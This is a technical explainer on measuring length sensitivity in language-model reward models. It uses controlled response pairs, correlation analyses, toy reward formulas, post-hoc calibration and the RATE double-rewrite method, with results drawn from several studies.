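# Measuring length sensitivity of reward models with controlled response pairs

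## Reward models, length, and what a controlled pair can isolate

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, called the reward, that is intended to measure the response's quality. Developers of language models use rewards in place of human judgements, which are too slow and expensive to collect at the scale training requires. Many reward models give higher rewards to longer responses even when the extra words add nothing. The size of this effect is hard to measure in ordinary text because longer answers are often better. Researchers therefore build or select pairs of responses in which they control length and quality separately, then compare the rewards.

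Length sensitivity is how much a reward changes when a response's length changes but its relevant content does not. Length bias is length sensitivity that quality does not justify. It can favor long or short answers, so a reward model that gives answers lower scores merely for being long also has a length bias. Most studies measure length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Some count words, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters.

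### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models are trained on preference data. Each item holds a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). The labels come from different sources in the three datasets used in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). In WebGPT, human annotators compared answers to open-ended questions; in Stack, upvotes on technical forums decided the label; and in RLCD, a language model wrote the worse response after being instructed to be unhelpful.

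The usual construction, as Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, describe it, takes a language model that already follows instructions and adds a final layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. Training then adjusts the whole model so that chosen responses score above rejected ones. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x. Then

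P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. For each pair, training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is small when the chosen response has a clearly higher reward than the rejected one and large when it has a lower reward. The formula has no term for correctness or helpfulness, so any feature of the text that helps predict the label can lower the loss, and length is one of the easiest features to learn.

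This formula uses only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference comparisons therefore identify a reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. If one answer scores 4 on one question and another scores 3 on a different question, the scores are little evidence of which answer is better. Controlled pairs avoid this problem by keeping the prompt the same.

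Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the finished reward model to train a second model, the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, the model from which training started. The algorithm maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. A larger β keeps the two policies closer together.

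Best-of-N uses the same scores without further training. A developer samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest reward. If length raises the score, best-of-N will tend to keep longer responses, and RLHF can teach the policy to write them.

### Why length enters the score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, uses a pair of responses from PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings, as a running example. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user might check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct and also many times longer. Training on this pair alone could produce a reward model that scores the correct president higher or one that scores longer answers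 higher, since either would fit the rater's label.

A few such pairs would do no harm if longer and shorter answers won equally often over the whole dataset, but longer ones win more often. Singhal and colleagues found that always picking the longer response would agree with the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. These imbalances are modest, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found chosen responses only slightly longer on average than rejected ones. The labels therefore favor length less than one might guess from how strongly some rewards correlate with it.

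Some of the preference for longer answers is legitimate. A longer answer may cover a case that a shorter one skips, or show the steps behind a result. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such reasons from length itself. Their judge was GPT-4, a language model prompted to compare answers, rather than a reward model in the sense used here. They split quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the response. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But the same answer pasted three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons with the single copy, so extra text hurt when it only repeated the answer. The split doesn't fully separate information from length, because their measure of information rises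 with word count and a rambling answer can score well on it.

The appropriate length also depends on the question. Bu and colleagues expect users to want a fuller answer when they ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, but consider a direct reply enough for a question about what gives garlic its spice. They also tested two methods meant to remove length from the reward altogether. An ordinary reward model trained on WebGPT matched 62.2% of the labels. Training on length-balanced data lowered this to 59.1%, and Odin, which learns separate length and quality scores and discards the length score, lowered it to 57.9%. With balanced data, the error rate fell from 64% to 37% on pairs where the shorter answer was chosen, but rose from 19% to 44% on pairs where the longer answer was chosen.

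Bu and colleagues interpret the lost accuracy as a sign that length has a legitimate role in human preference. That is plausible, but their results don't establish it. Their "length-sensitive" pairs are the ones in which annotators chose the longer response. If some annotators chose it because they were biased toward long text, removing that bias from a reward model would also lower its accuracy on those pairs.

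There is evidence that some labels have this flaw. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, treat length as a confounder, a factor related to both a response's content and its label, and name annotators' preference for longer sentences as one possible source. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning responses to clinical questions were systematically longer even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for patient safety. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 rated responses from PRISM. Among answers to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language were associated with ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities participants had said they cared about. Raters who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight. A single reward model trained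 on everyone's ratings has to average over such differences.

### Construct-irrelevant variance

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines a construct as the attribute that a test is meant to measure. Educational testing calls score differences that come from something other than the construct "construct-irrelevant variance". In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick names this as one of two major threats to the meaning of a test score. His example is a test of subject knowledge that demands so much reading that poor readers lose marks for material they know. The other threat is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out part of what it should cover.

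If a reward model gives a wrong answer more points because it is long, the gain is construct-irrelevant variance. Messick called this kind construct-irrelevant easiness, meaning that a response can score well without having the quality being measured. A reward model whose scores did not vary with length might have the opposite fault, if it gave a complete answer no more credit than a fragment.

Messick also warned that deciding what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". He wrote that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs to the broader construct of mathematical power. The same 300 extra tokens can be padding in one test and part of the answer in another, so anyone who reports a length bias has to say what quality means. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) do this by working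 with grade-school mathematics and requiring only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness stays the same.

Another approach is to test whether the model rewards length more than people do. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters of learners' writing, shows the calculation on simulated data. Length correlated 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the model's scores. The gap between model and human scores grew by 0.23 scale points for each standard deviation of length. The simulation had this effect built in, so the numbers are not evidence about real raters, but the usual checks of agreement and consistency earlier in the tutorial had all missed it. This approach is limited because it treats the human scores as sound, including any preference for length they contain.

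### Varying quality and length separately

The remedy is a crossed design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) used one to study essay marking in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* They sorted 1,308 student essays into three levels of quality and three of length. Only 15 of the 195 weak essays were long, and only 22 of the 350 strong ones were short. A random sample would have contained almost none of these essays, which are needed to separate a marker's response to quality from the response to length. The researchers therefore picked five essays for each of the nine combinations and gave them to 84 trainee teachers.

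The trainees marked long essays lower than short ones, mainly among the weak essays, where the average mark fell from 2.33 for short texts to 1.49 for long ones. This may reflect a bias against length, but expert markers set the quality levels, and they may themselves favour length. If they do, a long essay with an expert score of 2 might be worse than a short essay with the same score, and the trainees would be right to mark it lower. Reward-model tests have the same problem whenever their quality labels come from people or models with a length preference.

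With two levels of each factor, better or worse and longer or shorter, the design gives four comparisons:

- same quality, different length;
- same length, different quality;
- different quality, with the better answer longer;
- different quality, with the better answer shorter.

A sound reward should change little or not at all when only irrelevant length changes, and should change when quality does. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the same two requirements for language models that act as judges, and proves that meeting one does not imply meeting the other. A judge that never reacts to any edit, for example, would pass a test of stability. Judges that almost always kept their verdict under harmless edits (0.945 on a scale to 1) scored only 0.319 on responsiveness to edits that changed the substance.

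Real pairs rarely fit these categories exactly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that correlations mix several features together, and that isolating one requires pairs that differ mainly in that feature. Their example for length expands a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise to mention jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. Some of that is padding, but some is information a reader might reasonably want.

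### A toy reward

An invented reward model, free of such complications, shows what each comparison can detect. Let

reward = 2q + 0.01n,

where q is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of tokens. Quality here means correctness and nothing else, so the whole length term is bias. A correct answer of 100 tokens scores 2 + 1 = 3. A wrong answer of 400 tokens scores 0 + 4 = 4, and wins.

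| Comparison | Pair | Rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality, different length | correct, 400 tokens; correct, 100 tokens | 6 and 3 | longer answer leads by 3 |
| Same length, different quality | correct, 100 tokens; wrong, 100 tokens | 3 and 1 | correct answer leads by 2 |
| Better answer longer | correct, 400 tokens; wrong, 100 tokens | 6 and 1 | correct answer leads by 5 |
| Better answer shorter | correct, 100 tokens; wrong, 400 tokens | 3 and 4 | wrong answer leads by 1 |

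In the pair of equal quality, the longer response scores 3 points higher for 300 extra tokens, so the length effect is 0.01 points per token. Because correctness does not vary within the pair, this comparison can't show whether 3 points is large relative to the effect of correctness. Counting wins would be even less useful, because the longer response wins every such pair and would do so even if the coefficient were 0.0001.

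The toy model ranks every equal-length pair correctly, but a model with no length term would too, so perfect accuracy on these pairs does not rule out a serious length bias. Pairs in which the better answer is longer are the least informative of the four, because even a model that only counted tokens would rank them all correctly.

The toy model fails only when the correct answer is shorter than the wrong one by a wide enough margin. Correctness is worth 2 points and each token 0.01, so the two answers tie when the wrong one is 2 / 0.01 = 200 tokens longer, which is the break-even gap. On a test where every wrong answer is 150 tokens longer than the correct one, the model scores 100%. At 250 tokens it scores 0%. On an even mixture of the two it scores 50%, which a reader could easily mistake for guessing, although the model follows a fixed rule. Accuracy on such pairs is therefore hard to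 interpret without knowing the length gaps.

In the toy model, the length effect is the same for correct and wrong answers, and it never levels off. The effect may be less simple in a real reward model, as it was for the trainee teachers, who penalised length mostly in weak essays. Its direction can also vary. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalised them. If the toy formula is changed to 2q − 0.01n, the correct answer of 100 tokens beats the wrong one of 400 by 1 to −4, but the correct answer of 400 tokens loses to a wrong one of 100 by −2 to −1. This model would get every pair right in a test made up only of pairs with the better answer shorter.

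## Correlations between reward and length in ordinary responses

Before controlled pairs became common, researchers usually looked for length bias by scoring ordinary responses and checking whether the longer ones scored higher. This method is easy to apply because it requires no rewriting or quality labels. Researchers usually report the result as a correlation coefficient between −1 and 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relationship between reward and length is to a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely the ranking by reward matches the ranking by length.

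In an early study, Shen and colleagues scored 4,000 outputs from a language model that had not yet been through RLHF, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. When they plotted the scores against the logarithm of length, scores rose with length. They also trained a modified reward model alongside a small second model meant to absorb the length signal. The modified model's plot was more even, which they took as a sign of less bias. Neither plot shows whether the longer outputs were also better.

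Singhal and colleagues measured the pattern in the same year by sampling eight responses to each prompt, correlating length with reward among those eight, and averaging over prompts. The Pearson coefficients were 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. At 0.72, a linear fit on length explains about half of the variance in reward (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Another reward model, trained to prefer harmless answers, had a correlation of about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is often the most harmless reply.

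These correlations are much stronger than the modest preference for length in the labels. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the chosen and rejected rewards for each training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the reward models learned little from most pairs. When a model gave one response a much higher reward, that response was usually the longer one, even if annotators had rejected it. A modest imbalance in the labels can therefore become a strong correlation if the model learns little else.

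Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often at each length gap, lowered the correlation to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but only to 0.62 on RLCD. The WebGPT model's accuracy also dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Fein and colleagues reported more recent figures. They used an older reward model built on DeBERTa and four newer ones to score the responses in RewardBench 2, which gives each prompt a chosen response and one or more rejected ones. Skywork-Llama-8B is their short name for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the benchmark's public ranking at the time.

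| Reward model | Spearman correlation with length | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 26.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 79.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 85.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 89.4% |

The four newer, more accurate models have lower correlations between reward and length. These correlations are still positive, even though the same models penalised verbose answers, at least on the grade-school mathematics problems. The lower correlations therefore do not show that these models have a milder form of the same bias.

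### Why a correlation is not a sensitivity

A simpler statistic has the same weakness and makes it easier to see. Split the responses into long and short ones, and compare the average rewards:

naive estimate = mean reward of long responses − mean reward of short responses.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive method. Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

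Suppose we remove the length term from the earlier toy reward, so that a correct answer scores 2 and a wrong one scores 0, whatever their length. Suppose also that it scores twenty responses, and the long ones happen to be correct more often.

| Responses | Correct (reward 2) | Wrong (reward 0) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 long, 300 tokens each | 8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 short, 100 tokens each | 4 | 6 | 0.8 |

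The naive estimate is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, and the correlation between length and reward is 0.41, which is higher than the correlation for three of the five models on RewardBench 2. But padding any of these answers would not change its reward, so the 0.8 difference comes entirely from which responses are in the collection.

The estimate can even have the wrong sign. If the reward subtracts 0.001 per token, it now penalises length. The long responses average 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 and the short ones 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the naive estimate is still positive, at 0.6. Something similar may explain the results for the newer models in the benchmark, although the correlations alone can't confirm it.

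Reber and colleagues produced this error deliberately. Instead of a reward model, they used a sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a text is, so length should barely affect its scores. They drew sets of 9,374 film reviews, making long reviews more likely to be positive with each set. The naive estimate of the length effect changed greatly between sets, even though the classifier stayed the same. On real reward models, the naive method also gave much larger length effects than their own method, which compares rewrites of the same response.

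Like a count of wins, a correlation also gives no indication of how many reward points each extra token is worth.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The RewardBench 2 figures are pooled correlations, calculated over responses to many different prompts taken together. The figures from Singhal and colleagues are within-prompt correlations, calculated among responses to the same prompt and then averaged. The two can disagree completely, as in this invented case with three responses to each of two prompts:

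| Prompt | Lengths in tokens | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual question | 50, 100, 150 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Request for an explanation | 400, 450, 500 | 7, 6, 5 |

The Pearson correlation between reward and length is 0.82 across all six responses. But it is −1 within each prompt, because every extra token lowers the reward. Best-of-N with N = 3 would pick the shortest response for both prompts.

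Subtracting 5 from all three rewards for the second prompt lowers the pooled correlation from 0.82 to −0.70, but best-of-N still picks the same two answers. A pooled correlation therefore partly reflects per-prompt offsets that, as noted earlier, Bradley-Terry training does not determine.

The offset still matters when a developer filters a training set by keeping the highest-scoring responses across all prompts, because this compares rewards between prompts. The pooled correlation is the relevant one for this kind of filtering. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this by keeping the top 30% of a set of human-rated responses, first using the raw rewards and then after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average reward. The subtraction made the selected responses less helpful for all six reward models in its main analysis, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to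 4.

The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-N, since the candidates all answer the same prompt. Fein and colleagues measured both pooled and within-prompt correlations on the same responses, 64 for each of 512 open-ended prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark. Across five reward models, the average absolute correlation was 0.316 pooled and 0.10 within prompts. DeBERTa had the highest within-prompt correlation, 0.168. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had a pooled correlation of 0.369 on RewardBench 2, had a slightly negative within-prompt correlation of −0.061. On grade-school mathematics, DeBERTa reached 0.297, while the four newer models were between −0.024 and 0.030.

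A rough calculation shows how much the choice of figure matters. If reward and length follow a joint normal distribution among the candidates, then

expected length of the winner = average length + ρ × s × m,

where ρ is the within-prompt correlation, s is the standard deviation of length, and m is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.3 for N = 64. With s = 100 tokens, a correlation of 0.10 makes the winner about 23 tokens longer than the average candidate. Putting the pooled 0.316 into the formula by mistake would predict about 74.

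The same confusion can affect how people read a dataset. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic training set, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 between reward and length over 5,000 prompts with five responses each. It notes that the longest response won on only 30.8% of prompts and concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the rewards. That may be right, but the longest of five responses would win 20% of the time by chance, so it won about one and a half times as often as expected.

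The newer within-prompt correlations are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 from 2023, but they are only loosely comparable because the reward models and prompts differ. Fein and colleagues also drew all their candidates from one small language model. If those candidates varied little in length, the correlations would be lower even for a reward model that was equally sensitive to length.

Comparing responses to the same prompt does not separate length from quality. Among 64 attempts at a mathematics problem, the shortest may have stopped before reaching an answer. An accurate reward model would score these lower, so its rewards would correlate with length. The within-prompt correlation can describe how best-of-N selection will change length on those candidates, but it doesn't show whether the extra length improves the responses.

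### Subtracting the length trend

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried to remove the bias using only rewards and lengths, with no controlled pairs and no retraining. They assume that

observed reward = true reward + b(length),

where b is an unknown curve that depends only on the number of characters. They estimate it with locally weighted regression, which fits a separate straight line around each response.

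1. Take the responses closest in length to the one in question. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the method used the nearest 90% of the collection; on larger collections it used the nearest third.
2. Fit a straight line of reward against length, giving the most weight to the responses closest in length. The height of the line at the response's own length is the first estimate of b.
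3. Give less weight to responses whose rewards lie far from the fitted curve, and fit again. After a few rounds, a handful of extreme rewards can no longer distort the result.
4. Subtract the final estimate from the observed reward.

The regression curve can bend and adjusts to the scale of each reward model, unlike a fixed penalty per character. Huang and colleagues compared the two corrections on 33 reward models. The average absolute Spearman correlation between reward and length was 0.293 before any correction, 0.209 with a penalty of 0.001 per character, and 0.023 with the regression.

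The last figure is weak evidence that the bias has gone. They fitted the curve to the same 5,970 responses they used to measure the correlation, and subtracting a fitted trend will remove most of that trend whatever caused it. Their accuracy results are more informative. The regression and the penalty together raised the RewardBench score by 3.11 points on average.

The subtraction removes bias rather than quality only if the expected difference in true reward is zero for a pair of responses with any two given lengths, meaning that longer responses are no better or worse on average. The method also needs many responses around each length and a curve that changes slowly.

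The twenty invented responses violate the main assumption. Their average reward is 1.6 at 300 tokens and 0.8 at 100, so the calibration would subtract those amounts, lowering the reward for a long correct answer from 2 to 0.4 and for a short one from 2 to 1.2. The calibrated reward would have zero correlation with length, but it would be 0.8 lower for a long correct answer than for a short one, even though the original reward ignored length.

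In tests on real reward models, the correction can improve accuracy on one benchmark and overcorrect on another. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* applied the regression to FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.7% to 90.1%. RM-Bench varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy there fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the correct answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the incorrect answer was. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench stayed at 71.3%.

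Such overshooting may come from a mismatch between length and quality. It may also arise because the method fits a single curve to the responses to all prompts, and that curve can differ from the trend among responses to any one prompt. Best-of-N chooses among responses to the same prompt, so removing the pooled correlation may not remove the length preference that affects its choice.

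## Rewriting the same answer at different lengths

Lengthening an answer and scoring it again directly tests how length affects that answer's reward, which a correlation cannot show. Language models can easily lengthen answers, but they rarely change length alone, so the main difficulty is separating the effect of length from the effects of the other changes.

### The treatment effect of length

Reber and colleagues take their target quantity from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention does. Take a prompt X and imagine two versions of one response, a long one Y(1) and a short one Y(0), that match in every other respect. The average treatment effect (ATE) of length is

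ATE = E[r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0))],

where E is the average over prompts and responses. A dataset contains only one of the two versions. The naive estimate substitutes other responses for the missing one, while rewriting substitutes an edited copy of the same response.

Two narrower averages use the same difference. The effect on the treated (ATT) covers only responses that were originally long, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) covers only those that were originally short. The two differ if, for example, a reward model scores a one-line answer much higher after it is expanded but scores a 600-word answer about the same after it is cut to 500 words. The ATU is then large and the ATT small. A developer who worries that training will inflate short answers needs the ATU.

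RATE treats length as having two values, short and long, so the ATE is the points gained by going from short to long, not the points gained per token. Under the toy reward of 0.01 points per token, the ATE would be 1 if the rewriter typically added 100 tokens and 3 if it added 300.

### Rewriting twice

The researchers gave each response to GPT-4o with the instruction "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change *nothing* else", or the same instruction with "shorter". They added a warning not to answer any response phrased as a question, because the model had tended to do so.

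GPT-4o often changed more than the length of a response. It corrected typos, tidied lists and made the tone slightly more formal. While shortening one film review, it also removed stray HTML tags. If a reward model favors tidy text, anyone comparing an original with its rewrite will wrongly attribute the benefit of the tidying to length.

RATE deals with this by rewriting the answer a second time, back to its original length category, and comparing the two rewrites. Suppose the toy reward also subtracts 1 point for typos, and a correct 100-token answer contains some.

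| Version | Tokens | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | yes | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 |
| Lengthened | 300 | no | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Lengthened, then shortened | 100 | no | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The true effect of 200 extra tokens is 2 points. Comparing the lengthened version with the original gives 5 − 2 = 3 points, one of which comes from fixing the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives 5 − 3 = 2 points, because neither contains typos.

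The estimators follow the same pattern. Write L(y) for a lengthened version of y and S(y) for a shortened one:

- for a response that starts short, effect = r(L(y)) − r(S(L(y)));
- for a response that starts long, effect = r(L(S(y))) − r(S(y)).

The average effect for the short responses estimates the ATU, and the average for the long responses estimates the ATT. The ATE is the mean of the two, weighted by the number of responses in each group. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

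The second rewrite can reverse the result. One published example explains why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good. The original has about 70 words and scores 0.113 under ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the study. The lengthened version has about 117 words and scores 0.127, and the version shortened again has about 56 words and scores 0.138. Comparing the lengthened version with the original suggests that length raised the score by 0.013, while comparing it with the version shortened again suggests that length lowered the score by 0.011. GPT-4o had fixed some clumsy grammar in the original, which may explain part of the difference.

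The paper also lists the ArmoRM rewards for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations. Across these eight, the single-rewrite effect averages 0.019 and the double-rewrite effect averages 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect of length, but Reber and colleagues also found a large gap between the two methods on the full ELI5 sample.

### Whether length satisfies the assumptions

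The method depends on two assumptions. Write the reward as a sum, a + b, where a depends on length and on the content that rewriting leaves alone, and b depends on side features that the rewriter may alter, such as spelling, formatting and word choice. Reber and colleagues assume that

- the side features of a rewrite follow the same distribution whether GPT-4o was lengthening or shortening;
- the side features add to the reward separately, so that a corrected typo is worth as much in a long answer as in a short one.

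The average difference between the two rewrites is then

a(long) − a(short) + [average b after lengthening − average b after shortening].

If the side effects do not depend on direction, the bracketed term is zero and only the effect of length remains. Under these assumptions, the researchers prove that the estimates are correct on average and approach the true effect as the sample grows.

If additivity fails, the comparison still measures an effect of length, but that effect is specific to GPT-4o's writing style. Suppose bullet points raise the score of a long answer by 3 points but that of a short one by only 1, and GPT-4o puts them in both rewrites. The measured effect of length may then differ from the effect in the original text. The measured effect might even be more useful to a developer whose policy already writes in GPT-4o's style.

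The assumption about direction is harder to defend for length than for an attribute such as sentiment. A rewriter can change "worst" to "best" and back with little loss, but shortening an answer has to delete something that the rewriter cannot later restore. In the stretching example, GPT-4o kept a link to a source when it lengthened the answer and removed the link when it shortened the result. In another example, GPT-4o shortened a reply about leaving the website Digg and then lengthened it. The final version opens by calling the change "quite a journey", which the original's opening does not do.

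If the reward model gives a higher reward for the deleted material, the bracket is positive and RATE overstates the effect of length. In the toy example, suppose shortening also removes a caveat that adds 0.5 points to the reward. The last reward falls from 3 to 2.5, and the estimate rises from 2 to 2.5. If the reward model penalizes invented filler, RATE understates the effect. Neither a larger sample nor a combination of the ATT and ATU removes this error, because in both groups the long version comes from lengthening and the short one from shortening.

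If losing detail counts as part of becoming shorter, the ATE includes the reward for detail, some of which may be deserved. It then no longer measures length sensitivity as defined at the start, with the relevant content held fixed.

The number of rewrites can also affect the estimates, because each comparison pairs a version that GPT-4o has rewritten twice with one it has rewritten only once. If the second rewrite does further damage, it harms the short version when the process starts by lengthening and the long version when it starts by shortening. These errors cancel in the ATE if the damage is equal and the dataset has as many long originals as short ones, but they remain in the ATT and the ATU.

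GPT-4o also rewrote the answers without seeing the prompt. The prompt often determines which details an answer can omit, although Reber and colleagues thought that leaving it out might not matter for length.

### Tests with a known answer

To check that the side effects of rewriting cancel out, the researchers planted typos in film reviews that start with a vowel and then estimated how starting with a vowel affects the reward. GPT-4o corrected many of the typos while changing the opening words. The first letter should make almost no difference to the reward, so a large estimate would mean that the typos had distorted it.

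Three of the ten published samples start with a vowel. ArmoRM scored these originals 0.021 lower on average than their first rewrites, in which GPT-4o had corrected typos, so a single rewrite would suggest a penalty for opening vowels. The average difference between the two rewrites was less than 0.0001. GPT-4o was asked to remove the opening vowel but did so in only one of the three, so these samples show that comparing two rewrites cancels the effect of correcting typos, but they don't show the effect of the first letter.

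A second test measured the effect of length on the sentiment classifier's score, using the film reviews described earlier. The sets ranged from a balanced one, in which half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero in every set, unlike the naive estimate. Each set had 9,148 reviews after the researchers dropped texts that exceeded 512 tokens before or after rewriting.

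This is good evidence that rewriting for length did not shift sentiment much in one direction, but it provides little evidence about whether the rewrites lost details. A sentiment classifier may give a review the same score with or without a citation or caveat, whereas a reward model may not. The typo test has a similar gap, because changing the first word of a review does not require the rewriter to remove or invent content.

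A third experiment tested helpfulness, an attribute that should affect the reward. The researchers estimated its effect under ArmoRM on 5,148 human-rated responses while making the helpful responses increasingly complex. The naive estimate rose as helpfulness and complexity became more correlated. Both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied less. The method can therefore return a stable nonzero effect, although this experiment did not vary length.

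### Smaller length effects in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied both methods to three reward models with high scores on RewardBench: FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM. They expressed the effects as Cohen's d, a difference in means divided by a standard deviation, so that models with different reward scales could appear on one chart. They plotted the effects and their 95% intervals as bars without printed values, so it is easier to compare the effects than to read their exact sizes.

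For FsfairX, the naive estimate of the length effect was much larger than RATE's. OffsetBias, which its developers built to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, showed no length bias but penalised complex writing. ArmoRM also had little length bias, and it did not penalise complexity.

The researchers concluded that earlier evaluations may have overstated FsfairX's length bias, and suggested that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. The FsfairX result also fits the overcorrection on RM-Bench described in the previous section, because much of the length trend that the regression subtracted may have reflected quality.

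The broader suggestion goes further than the evidence from three models. It also depends on comparing the length effect with zero, which is the right target if the longer rewrite is exactly as good as the shorter one. Checking that requires someone to judge the rewrites.

### Asking people about the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected such judgements for 100 one-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. GPT-4o answered each question, then lengthened its answer and shortened the lengthened version, this time with access to the question. Three people judged each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided which was better. After the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, 89 pairs remained.

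They scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, known as Skywork. For pair i, let dᵢ be the reward of the longer version minus the reward of the shorter one. Let mᵢ be 1 if dᵢ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be 1 if most people preferred the longer version and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

skew rate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

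The skew rate is how often the reward model prefers the longer version. The miscalibration rate is how often the model and the human majority disagree.

On average, the reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of comparisons, while people preferred it in 33.7%. With 89 pairs, a rough 95% interval is 50% to 70% for the models and 24% to 44% for people. The difference in length correlated 0.67 with the reward models' choices and −0.09 with people's. The models' correlation can be this high even though they chose the longer version only 60% of the time, if they chose it mainly when the length gap was large.

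The training labels do not explain this preference in any simple way. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, the chosen response was longer in 44.6% and shorter in 51.6%. The researchers argue that standard training amplifies small imbalances in the data, but this imbalance favored shorter responses, so amplification alone can't explain why the models prefer longer ones. The models might have learned to reward features that usually come with length, such as apparent thoroughness, or they might have inherited the preference from the language models they were built on.

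The paper gives the miscalibration rate for length only in a chart, but numbers in the text limit its range. The rate is at least 60.1 − 33.7 = 26.4%, the gap between the skew rates, because a model that matched people on every pair would have the same skew as they do. The rate averaged 39.4% across the five features studied. It was 12.6% for structure, 40.6% for sycophancy, and more than 50% each for jargon and vagueness, so it must be less than 44% for length.

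Three language models acting as judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also favored the amplified versions more often than people did, so the pattern extends beyond reward models. They differed most from human preferences on length and vagueness.

### Matching the rate without matching the choices

A reward model can have the same skew rate as people and still rank many pairs differently. Suppose that, out of ten pairs, people prefer the longer version in pairs 1, 2 and 3, and a model scores it higher in pairs 4, 5 and 6. Both have a skew rate of 30%, but they rank six pairs differently, so the miscalibration rate is 60%.

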